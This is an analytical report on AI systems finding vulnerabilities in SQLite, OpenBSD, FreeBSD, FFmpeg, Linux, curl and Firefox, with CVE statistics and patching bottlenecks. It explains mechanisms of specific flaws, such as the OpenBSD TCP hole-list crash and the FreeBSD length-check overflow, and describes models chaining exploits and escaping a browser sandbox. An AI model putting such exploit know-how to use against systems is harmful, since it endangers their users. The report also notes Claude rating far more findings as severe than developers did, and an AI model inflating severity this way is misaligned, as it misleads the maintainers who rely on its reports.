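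## What AI found in code that people and fuzzers had tested for years

Six well-known projects have both a long security record and published results from an AI search: SQLite, OpenBSD, FFmpeg, the Linux kernel, curl and Firefox. AI systems found flaws in all six, but the flaws varied a lot in severity. The one flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in curl was minor, while hundreds of the flaws in Linux let an ordinary user take full control of the machine.

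### SQLite

SQLite is a small database engine built into phones, browsers and many other programs. Its developers have a large test suite, and OSS-Fuzz also fuzzes it. The fuzzer AFL was good at finding SQLite bugs in 2015, but by 2024 Google Project Zero thought AFL had reached a natural saturation point there.

In the autumn of 2024, Google's agent Big Sleep found the SQLite flaw involving a column number of −1. The developers fixed it the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release, so no users were at risk.

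After AFL failed to rediscover the flaw, Google's researchers made the task easier, for example by adding the necessary keywords to AFL's dictionary. They concluded that AFL could find the flaw quickly only if one of its starting inputs was very close to the input that caused the crash.

This discovery is good evidence that an AI agent can find what a general-purpose fuzzer misses. But the faulty line was new, so the discovery is little help in judging SQLite's long record.

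A second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, did reach users. A query could contain more aggregate terms, such as sums and counts, than SQLite had columns for, which could corrupt memory. Google announced in July 2025 that its threat researchers had seen signs of attackers preparing to use an unknown SQLite flaw, and that Big Sleep had used the researchers' clues to find it. According to Google, only the attackers had known about the flaw until then. It was missing from public records only because they hadn't disclosed it. Since people had already found the flaw without Big Sleep, and Big Sleep had clues about where to look, the case is weak evidence that AI can find flaws people can't.

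### OpenBSD

Carlini and colleagues paid under $20,000 for the thousand runs on OpenBSD. The most serious flaw they found was the 27-year-old one, which let anyone who could open a network connection to an OpenBSD machine crash it repeatedly. It did not let them run code or read data.

The flaw is in the code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiving computer confirms which ones have arrived. In the original design, the receiver could confirm only that it had every byte up to a certain point. If the third of ten packets went missing, it could confirm the first two, and the sender would resend the other eight. An extension from 1996 lets the receiver confirm separate ranges, and OpenBSD added it in 1998.

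To use the extension, the sender keeps a list of holes, which are ranges of bytes it has sent but the receiver has not confirmed. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list has one hole, from 11 to 14. When another confirmation arrives, OpenBSD shrinks or deletes the holes that the confirmation covers. Then, if the confirmation reveals a new gap, OpenBSD adds a hole to the end of the list.

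Three details of this code each look harmless:

- **A missing check.** The code checks that the end of a confirmed range is plausible, but not the start. This seems not to matter, because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10.
- **An unhandled case.** If a single confirmation deletes the only hole and also adds a new one, the code tries to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer exists, and the kernel crashes. This seems impossible, because the start of the range would have to be no later than the start of the hole and also later than the highest byte confirmed so far.
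- **A shortcut for comparing numbers.** TCP's byte numbers go back to zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock. To decide which of two numbers comes first, the code goes the shorter way round. That gives the right answer for numbers that are close together, as they always are in real traffic.

A clock face shows how the three combine. Suppose the hole starts at 1 o'clock and the highest confirmed byte is at 3 o'clock. Going the shorter way round, 8 o'clock is five hours before 1 and five hours after 3, so a number there meets both conditions, which seemed to exclude each other. The kernel doesn't check the start of the range, so an attacker can send such a number and make the kernel delete its only hole and crash.

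Good reviewers could understandably miss this flaw, because seeing it requires having all three details in mind at once. Someone who noticed the missing check could correctly argue that it did no harm by itself, and someone who noticed the unhandled case could give what looked like a proof that it never happens. Fuzzing would also struggle to find the flaw, since it would need a live connection with exactly one hole and a number from a narrow range. OpenBSD's rule of fixing every bug without asking whether it matters would have removed the flaw, but only if somebody had noticed the missing check.

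This finding shows that careful auditing had not removed every serious mistake from OpenBSD's network code. But it doesn't contradict OpenBSD's slogan, which is about outsiders taking over a machine, because a thousand runs by a very capable model found nothing that serious.

Using the same set-up, Mythos Preview found a more serious flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system. It scanned hundreds of files over several hours, found a 17-year-old flaw in the part of the kernel that shares files over a network, and wrote a working exploit for it. The flaw let anyone on the internet take complete control of a machine running this service, without a password. An independent company later got the older Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

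The mistake in FreeBSD was much plainer than the one in OpenBSD. The code copied part of an incoming message into a 96-byte space, but its length check allowed up to 400 bytes. A competent reviewer who read that function carefully would probably have seen the problem, so it probably lasted 17 years because nobody had read it that way. The same model found both of these old flaws, but only the OpenBSD one, which seems much harder for people to spot, suggests that the model finds flaws that careful readers miss.

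### FFmpeg

Researchers have written papers about how to fuzz media libraries like FFmpeg. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on FFmpeg several hundred times for roughly $10,000.

The best-known result is the 16-year-old flaw in its decoder for H.264, a very common video format. The decoder uses a number to mean "no slice", but a real slice can have the same number. When the decoder smooths the edges between blocks of pixels, it checks a table to see whether the neighbouring block belongs to the same slice. If the current slice has the "no slice" number, the decoder mistakes an empty position beyond the picture for a real neighbour and writes outside its memory.

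The history of this flaw partly excuses the earlier reviewers. FFmpeg's developers used one number for two meanings when they added the decoder in 2003, but this became a vulnerability only when they reorganised the code in 2010. The original code was safe, so anyone who approved it was right to do so. To catch the problem in 2010, a reviewer would have had to connect the change with a seven-year-old assumption elsewhere in the decoder.

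An attacker who got someone to open a specially made video could write a few bytes in the wrong place and crash the program. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical, so it is much better evidence that AI can find obscure flaws than that FFmpeg was dangerous to use. The same search found other important vulnerabilities, including some in the decoders for H.264 and the newer formats H.265 and AV1. FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of these by April 2026.

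### The Linux kernel

People who followed Linux closely knew it had many flaws, since Google's syzbot had been reporting new ones for years. People trusted it because many developers read the code and because its layers of defence make most single flaws hard to exploit.

Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025 on ksmbd, the file server inside the kernel. He started with a vulnerability he had found by hand, a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. He gave the model the about 3,300 lines of code needed to understand the flaw and told it 100 times to look for flaws of this type. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan counts another 28 reports as false. (That makes 102, so either some runs produced two reports or one of the counts is slightly off.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in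 none.

Even a success rate of 8% is useful, because the search can be run many times. If the runs are independent, 28 of them give a 90% chance of at least one correct report, along with about 8 false ones to rule out.

Heelan then gave o3 the code for all the server's commands, about 12,000 lines. It found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, and at that rate it would need about 230 runs for a 90% chance of finding the flaw. But another run reported a similar flaw that he had not known about. Two network connections can share a session in ksmbd. If one of them logs off, the server releases the user's record while the other connection may still be using it. To see the flaw, a reader has to follow two sequences of events happening at the same time. According to the model's report, an attacker could use it to corrupt the kernel's memory and run code there. Heelan estimated that there was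 about 1 useful report for every 50 useless ones.

Heelan also learned from the new report that his proposed fix for the first flaw was incomplete. When he reread the model's earlier reports on that flaw, he found the same error in some and a note that the fix was not enough in others. He considers language models much closer to human code auditors than to fuzzers.

This is a fairly weak test of Linux's record, because Linux has included ksmbd only since 2021 and Heelan had already found several flaws in it on his own. The results are more useful for judging what a demonstration on a small piece of code can prove. Epoch AI relays a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws in Anthropic's showcase. But recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a whole kernel, since Heelan's success rate fell from 8% to 1% when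 the amount of code he gave the model grew less than fourfold.

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude Code to find older flaws in the Linux kernel, which an attacker can reach over the network. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a conference talk in which he presented several cases of the kernel writing past the end of a block of memory. One of these flaws had been there for 23 years. "I have never found one of these in my life before," he said. Since he is a security researcher, his remark is decent evidence that such flaws are hard for people to find, although we can't infer from it how many people had searched that part of the kernel.

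Carlini called these flaws remotely exploitable, but an attacker using one would still have to get past the kernel's other defences to control the machine. Those defences stopped Mythos Preview from building a working remote exploit in its several thousand scans.

The model did far better when it started with an ordinary user's account. It built nearly a dozen exploits that gave that user full control of the machine, each by linking two, three or four vulnerabilities. An attacker needs to link them because a single flaw usually allows only one forbidden action. For instance, Linux places its code and data at random positions in memory, so an attacker who can write to the kernel's memory also needs a second flaw that reveals those positions to know what the write will hit. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences which only make an attack tedious may lose much of their value, because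 a model can get through tedious steps quickly. They still recommend defences that impose a hard barrier, including random memory positions.

Mythos Preview also built exploits from known Linux flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 memory flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to gain full control with them succeeded. Syzkaller had reported one of these flaws in 2024 as the kernel reading outside the permitted memory. The sanitizer had flagged only the first bad access, but the kernel then wrote to the same wrong place, which is much more dangerous. The exploit needs a permission that most hardened machines deny to ordinary users, but the case shows that a flaw found by fuzzing can be recorded as less serious than it is.

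The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* reports on a 2026 flaw that let a short Python script gain full control on many versions of Linux. Researchers at Xint Code developed the exploit after having a language model search the kernel for "about an hour". Like the $50 cost of the run that found the OpenBSD flaw, that figure covers only a search that happened to succeed.

OpenAI's $1.21 million run is by far the largest published search. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a single scan with a then-unreleased model. All 948 privilege escalation flaws it found require an attacker who can already run code on the machine, so they are consistent with the earlier failure to break in over the network. They are a serious problem for anyone who relies on Linux to keep users of the same machine separate.

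People were already discussing a third of these flaws in public, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*. The other 630 or so cost roughly $1,900 each to find, if the whole cost of the search is divided among them. Some of the publicly discussed flaws may also be real discoveries, because developers can discuss a bug as an ordinary crash without realising that it gives an attacker control of the machine.

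The overlap gives a rough idea of how much other searchers had missed. If OpenAI's agents had drawn their 948 flaws at random from all the kernel's privilege escalation flaws, public discussion would have covered about a third of the total. But everyone tends to find the easy flaws first, which makes the overlap larger than random sampling would, so the public probably knew about less than a third.

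### curl

Of the projects with old security records, curl had the best result. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability in its code and made four false reports, which curl's maintainers said was not many.

One explanation for the result is that curl's code was good to begin with. Epoch AI favours the explanation that curl's maintainers had already used other AI scanners, which found whatever Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. Running Mythos Preview on a version of curl from before the first AI scan could help show which is right. If it found many serious flaws, that would support Epoch AI's explanation. If it again found almost none, that would be some of the best evidence so far that a security record set against human attackers can hold up against a strong model.

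A search with few runs can also miss serious flaws. OpenBSD's worst flaw turned up once in about a thousand runs, so a search of fifty runs would most likely have missed it. Epoch AI does not say how many runs the curl result is based on. Even after a long search, there could still be flaws that Mythos Preview cannot find.

### Firefox

In the spring of 2026, AI also seemed to have changed little about the kinds of flaws found in Firefox. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview on a par with elite researchers but saw no entirely new classes of flaw.

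That is reassuring for people who design defences, because protection against a whole class of flaws still works however cleverly somebody finds the next one. But many flaws may remain, since a browser could contain a hundred more use-after-free flaws and no new class. A company can also run as many copies of a model as it can pay for, whereas an elite researcher can study only one piece of code at a time.

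Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities in every major browser. They worked with the model to extend an exploit for one unnamed browser so that an attacker could write to the operating system's kernel once a user visited a web page. The extended exploit got past the browser's sandbox and the operating system's own protections.

In November 2026, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Cyber, had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. Some may be in code that Mozilla had added since the spring, but it is hard to believe that all of them are, and Mozilla had already been using Mythos Preview for months. The same announcement credits the model with finding a critical flaw, rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, in Brotli,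 a compression library that browsers rely on.

So Mozilla's judgement in the spring may have been right about the kinds of flaws in Firefox but may also have led outsiders to underestimate how many were left.

### Which records held

The table gives the worst published result of each search. The searches used different models and budgets and looked for different types of flaw, so the table is not a ranking of the software.

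| Target | Search | Worst published result | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, 2024 | Big Sleep, starting from recent changes | Memory corruption, fixed before release | Probably exploit it by running a query |
| SQLite, 2025 | Big Sleep, with clues about an expected attack | Memory corruption in released versions | Corrupt memory with a query; attackers already knew of it |
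| OpenBSD | Mythos Preview, 1,000 runs, under $20,000 | 27-year-old flaw | Crash the machine over the network |
| FreeBSD | Mythos Preview, several hours | 17-year-old flaw | Take full control over the internet |
| FFmpeg | Mythos Preview, several hundred runs, about $10,000 | 16-year-old flaw (the best-known result) | Crash the program with a video |
| Linux, ksmbd | o3, 100 runs on 12,000 lines | Use-after-free | Possibly run code in the kernel over the network |
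| Linux | Mythos Preview, several thousand scans | Nearly a dozen exploits that link several flaws | Take full control from an ordinary account |
| Linux | OpenAI's agents, $1.21 million | 948 privilege escalation flaws | Take full control from an ordinary account |
| curl | Mythos Preview, after other AI scanners | One low-severity flaw | Little |
| Firefox | GPT-6 Cyber, after months of other AI searches | 81 high-severity flaws | Depends on the flaw |

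A project's age does not predict whether its results were good or bad. All of these projects are more than twenty years old, and curl is roughly as old as OpenBSD's faulty TCP code. Heavy fuzzing does not predict the results either, since FFmpeg and Linux have both been fuzzed heavily.

Earlier AI searches explain curl's result better, but they can't fully explain it, because Firefox had them too. A likely reason for the difference is the amount of code and how fast it changes. Linux and Firefox each have many millions of lines, and their developers add more every week. curl is tiny by comparison, so a few thorough searches can cover all of it, and the fixes stay relevant for longer. The comparison is not quite fair to Firefox, though, because the curl result dates from the spring and came from an older model than GPT-6 Cyber.

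Security records also held up better where an attacker had to get past several independent obstacles. Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that it could reach over the network, but the kernel's other defences stopped it from exploiting them. In FreeBSD's file-sharing code, the usual defences happened not to apply, and one simple mistake was enough to give an attacker control of the machine. Linux's same layers of defence failed repeatedly against a user with an account on the machine, who starts much closer to the kernel.

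Some of the contrast comes from the difference in spending. OpenAI spent about sixty times as much on Linux as Anthropic spent on OpenBSD, and it used a model that came out half a year later. At the average cost per flaw in OpenAI's run, $20,000 would have paid for finding about 16 exploitable flaws in Linux, all useful only to someone who could already run code on the machine. OpenBSD still does fairly well in that comparison, but a thousand runs with one model in April 2026 was a small search by the standards of November 2026.

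## What the public vulnerability statistics show

Companies choose which of their AI searches to publish, so a few striking results from Linux or OpenBSD could give a misleading picture of software in general. Public vulnerability records are a useful check, since they cover thousands of products that nobody has written a blog post about. The records for 2026 contain far more flaws than before, and a larger share of the flaws are serious. There is no clear change so far in how quickly developers fix flaws or how soon attackers use them.

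### Ten months of CVE records

Lbath and colleagues collected 503 statements about what AI vulnerability research would do, from AI companies, software maintainers, government agencies and researchers. They reduced these to seven expected effects and compared them with public data. Their main source was the CVE list of 31 October 2026, which has 304,028 records published since 2018. Data on repair times came from Chrome's bug tracker and a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software vendors. Data on attacks came from public collections of exploit code and the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

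| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 (2025) | 89,749 |
| Share rated critical or high | 46% (2025) | 56% (July to October) |
| Records naming an AI system as finder | 268 (2025) | 2,290 (January to October) |
| People and groups credited, January to October | 3,987 (2025) | 10,326 |
| Median days from report to fix | 96 to 119 (each year from 2016) | in the same range |
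| Median days from CVE record to listed attack | 2 to 5 (each year from 2022) | in the same range |
| Median days from CVE record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 (2020 to 2025) | 5 |

Almost all of the rise in CVE records came after January 2026. That month had 4,302 new records, slightly more than the 2025 monthly average of about 3,960, but October had 16,949. Records increased in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest organisations that issue them.

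Severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month between July and October as in 2025, but most of the increase followed the overall rise in records. Among the flaws the researchers could date, the share of old ones grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. They could date most kernel flaws but only 2 to 3% of the others, so the result covers a small part of all software. If AI systems were mainly finding flaws that people cannot see, we would probably expect a bigger shift towards old flaws.

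Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software as in the year before. From 2019 to 2025, that number never grew by more than a factor of 1.3 in a year. Third parties, such as independent researchers and bug bounty programmes, published 1.6 times as many records as in the year before. Lbath and colleagues take this to mean that the owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery so far.

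Newcomers are also finding more flaws. Finders not credited in any earlier record received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. Their share had been falling for years before 2026.

By October the records showed no sign that the surge was ending, though some practitioners expect it to end once AI systems have searched the existing code. In the survival model, a fixed group of searchers finds fewer flaws each month as developers remove the easy ones. A count that keeps rising therefore suggests that the searchers' effort or ability is growing faster than the stock of findable flaws is shrinking.

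### How reporting habits and CVE rules change the count

A CVE count depends on how hard people search, what they report and which reports an issuer decides to number. For example, TechSpot (2026) describes a graph by the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman in which kernel versions 6.9 to 6.19 had around 500 CVEs each. The number rose to about 1,000 with version 7.0, passed 1,500 with version 7.2 and is now approaching 2,000. AI tools found most of the recent CVEs.

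Since early 2024 the kernel's developers have issued their own CVE numbers, giving one to almost any bug fix that might affect security. This makes the kernel's counts much higher than they would be if only proven vulnerabilities were numbered. But version 6.9 came out after the policy began, so the policy cannot explain the rise from 500 to nearly 2,000.

TechSpot also notes that the vast majority of the kernel's CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and old features. The maintainers have responded partly by deleting code, which also removes any undiscovered flaws in it. The deleted code includes the whole subsystem for ISDN, an old way of sending data over telephone lines.

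A single search can greatly change a vulnerability count. OpenAI's October run found 948 exploitable kernel flaws, almost twice the number of CVEs in a typical release before 2026. That number reflected an unusually large search paid for by one company, but someone who saw only the count might conclude that the kernel had become much less secure that autumn.

The CVE list also leaves out many vulnerabilities. Ding and Le Goues found CVE entries for hardly any of the OSS-Fuzz bugs they studied. If the developers had requested a CVE number for each of those bugs that affected security, the list would have grown by thousands without any change in the software. Six busy issuers of CVE numbers (GitHub, the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) also account for two thirds of the rise in 2026.

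The severity figures are somewhat more reliable. Lbath and colleagues count a flaw as critical or high if it scores at least 7 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. To check whether the mix of issuers explained the change, they held that mix fixed at its 2025 composition. On that basis, severe flaws made up 38% of the total in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in the four months from July 2026. Their share had been growing by about four percentage points a year before the surge, and then grew by eleven.

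It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 list an AI system as the finder. This is a lower limit, because 57% of the year's records list no finder and many human finders do not mention their tools. The records that list an AI system were about as severe as other records from the same issuers. Either AI systems find flaws of ordinary severity, or they also found many of the flaws in the other records.

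### Better models or bigger budgets

Epoch AI tried to isolate the effect of Claude Mythos Preview by counting high and critical CVEs at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its partners access to the model, and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected further growth, because flaws often enter the public record some time after discovery. For the same reason, some of April's flaws may have been found with older models.

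The timing suggests that Mythos Preview contributed to the jump in CVEs, but Anthropic's usage credits and OpenAI's Daybreak programme also paid for much more searching. The CVE count reflects only the product of the flaws' discovery rates, which a better AI system raises, and the search effort, which grows with the budget, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the jump came from each.

Testing an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget could separate these explanations. OpenAI's two Linux runs come fairly close to such a test, and the fall in cost between them suggests that better systems explain part of the later rise. The curl result is evidence against this, since earlier AI scanners had left Mythos Preview almost nothing to find there.

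### Whether small models can find the same flaws

If small, cheap models could already find the flaws in Anthropic's showcase, the surge would be due more to spending than to a leap in ability. Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the startup AISLE, makes a version of this argument. He holds that the system around a model matters more than the model, and his company sells its own system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

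In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the function that contains FreeBSD's 17-year-old flaw and specified that a particular length value came from the network. All eight found the overflow, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). Results varied more on the OpenBSD flaw. One small open-weight model worked out the main chain of reasoning behind the crash, while another classified the code as robust.

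Fort says that these tests did not measure the ability to search a whole codebase. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise says that the models succeeded when somebody told them where to look and what kinds of bug to look for.

A reader then noticed that one of the models still reported a vulnerability after FreeBSD had fixed the function. Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but also flagged the fixed version in 12 of 18. A program that flagged every function would have done just as well on the vulnerable version. The models identified the right copying operation and mostly calculated the remaining space correctly, so their answers were not random. But a tool with this error rate would give maintainers many false reports.

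David and Gervais (2026) set a harder test in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They chose six flaws they could link to Mythos Preview, including the FreeBSD flaw, the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw. They gave three models the relevant file or files for each flaw (518 to 4,461 lines of code) but no description of the mistake. Each model had three attempts per flaw.

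Only 6 of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 made five of those finds, three on FreeBSD and two on a memory flaw in how FFmpeg handles the JPEG XS video format. No model found the OpenBSD flaw or the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw. Usually a model settled early on other suspicious code in the same file.

Both experiments tested Kimi K2, an open-weight model. When Fort gave it the FreeBSD function, it found the overflow, and it also did well on the OpenBSD function. When David and Gervais gave it the whole files, it missed both flaws in all three attempts. The prompts and set-ups differed, but these results, like Heelan's with o3, suggest that a model does much better when someone has already picked out the right code.

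Three attempts are too few to rule out a rare success. A model that succeeds in 8% of runs, as o3 did in Heelan's first test, would fail three times in a row 78% of the time. A campaign with hundreds of runs might therefore find flaws that all three models missed.

Fort's second experiment, described in *System Over Model*, did search a whole codebase. A single program passed every file in the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, to GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. The model described each file, looked for memory errors, and then reviewed its own findings over several rounds. The weekend's experiments, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost a total of under $100.

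Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. With help from coding assistants, Fort examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, and several were real. One was a memory error in networking code that was about 26 years old. FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how serious it was. Nobody knows how many of the remaining findings were correct. If a scanner wrongly flagged even 1% of 35,000 files, it would produce 350 false reports. Fort also concedes that this method would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's main system has found.

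The experiments support part of his argument. Cheap models can find plain mistakes like FreeBSD's missing length check if somebody runs them over all the code and checks the output, and such mistakes could make up a good part of the 2026 surge. Most models had trouble with the OpenBSD flaw even when given the right function or file. A CVE count weights both kinds of flaw equally, so it is a poor measure of how well a program would resist attack after people had removed its plain mistakes.

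### Repair and attack times

The repair times in the table are steady, but the Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw, and that deadline probably keeps the median near 120 days regardless of other changes. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the sample mostly shows that vendors still handle ordinary reports at the old pace. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but its data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

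According to Chrome's tracker, developers fixed bugs from reports that name an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days in 2026, compared with 36 to 45 days for external reports in general. But a large company with its own security staff is the easiest case, and many bugs reported in bulk to smaller projects are still unfixed.

The attack figures cover only flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record. If attackers exploited ten flaws in one year and a hundred in the next, with a median delay of four days in both years, this measure would not show the tenfold increase. Lbath and colleagues also had to stop at records published by mid-July 2026 to leave enough time for attacks to appear, so their data does not cover flaws disclosed after the release of GLM 5.3 in August.

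Other measures had been changing before AI could have been the cause. Lbath and colleagues cite the security company Mandiant, which put the average time from a patch to the first attack at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and 5 days for 2023. By 2025 its estimate was minus 7 days, meaning attacks typically began a week before the patch. Most of that fall came before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

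Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady times. Defenders may be handling the extra flaws without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale in ways the catalogues capture. They say it is not yet possible to tell from the records which explanation is right.

### Attacks in practice

In early November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited the surge in discovered flaws as a warning, but its experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

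The attackers' methods help reconcile these two statements. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that they used frameworks, originally built for authorised security testing, in which AI agents carry out an intrusion. They combined these with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. A typical one might be a forgotten access key, which has no CVE number and which an agent can now find in minutes. Attacks of this kind can multiply even if attackers exploit no more newly discovered flaws than before.

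The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. Even so, some victims were large organisations. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

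Earlier in the year, *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the think tank CSIS, described a similar pattern. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but most relied on existing methods. CSIS also cites findings that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and that weaknesses in passwords and other identity controls played a material part in almost 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations.

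There are early signs that new flaws will not stay secret for as long as they used to. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks of each other. Exploitation attempts began before the agreed publication date. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. If they are right, the low rediscovery rate researchers once estimated for private zero-days is out of date.

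The rarity of attacks that exploit new flaws is weak evidence that well-audited software can resist AI. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password has little reason to pay even $1,279 for a kernel vulnerability, so most real attacks never test the software with the best security records.

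## Whether AI-led repair can build a new record

If developers repeatedly search their code with the best available AI model and fix what it finds, they may build a record that is evidence of security against AI attackers. In the survival model, this works as long as the attacker's tool resembles the defender's. The new record could be more informative than the old one, because developers can log which model they ran, how many times and at what cost, whereas nobody wrote down how many people had read OpenBSD's network code or for how long.

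AI-led repair has had some early successes. OpenAI reports that its researchers found three exploitable flaws in V8 that developers fixed within days of introducing them. It also found a Firefox flaw that Mozilla fixed two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into popular software. Five of the six Firefox entrants then withdrew, and nobody broke into Firefox at the contest.

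But a search protects users only after someone finds a flaw, confirms it, writes a patch and releases it, and the users install it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the other steps.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with partners such as Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. It gave these partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, so most of the support paid for use of the model rather than for the people who would have to deal with its findings.

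Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. By April, developers had patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities it had found. The table compares the totals for May with those that Anthropic (2026) published in November. Coopersmith (2026) passed on some of the May totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
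|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has produced, before anyone has checked it. The share of reported flaws that have been patched is therefore a fairer measure of repair than the share of candidates. That share of reports doubled in five months, but the number of reported flaws without a patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458.

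Confirming the findings is the first bottleneck. By November outside security firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. They confirmed 94% of those, but Anthropic lacked the capacity to report many of the confirmed flaws by then. It sent 3,225 other findings to developers without outside review, sometimes at the developers' request, which is faster for Anthropic but leaves the checking to the developers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to judge the other nine. Companies that search their own code also have to check for false findings. Axios reports that about 30% of the findings at Palo Alto Networks were false, although the rate fell as the company taught the models about its products.

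Developers also can't rely on Claude's severity ratings to decide what to patch first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looked at findings that both Claude and the software's developers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the developers rated 51.3% that way.

A severe flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That is reasonable for one flaw, but not for a small project that receives dozens at once. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down its reports. Companies with paid staff do much better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes'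 *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Patching is therefore slow mainly where volunteers must fix flaws that strangers report.

VulnCheck's main criticism is that developers fixed only 15 more flaws between early September and early November, but this count comes from a public ledger that Anthropic updates in occasional batches. Anthropic's own total rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period, or a little over 100 patches a month. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, finds the criticism only partly justified and points out that outsiders cannot count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Even by Anthropic's figures, though, its models added more than 50 candidate flaws for every flaw that developers patched in those two months.

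OpenAI's Patch the Planet puts more of its effort into repair. Engineers from Trail of Bits agree with each project on what help it wants, then reproduce every finding and write patches and tests in the form the project prefers. By June 2026 they had identified hundreds of security issues in 19 projects, and the projects had accepted dozens of patches. The approach spares volunteers much of the work, but it is hard to extend to thousands of projects because Trail of Bits committed its entire security research team to the first round. OpenAI and its partners took about two months to coordinate the response to one set of critical flaws in PHP.

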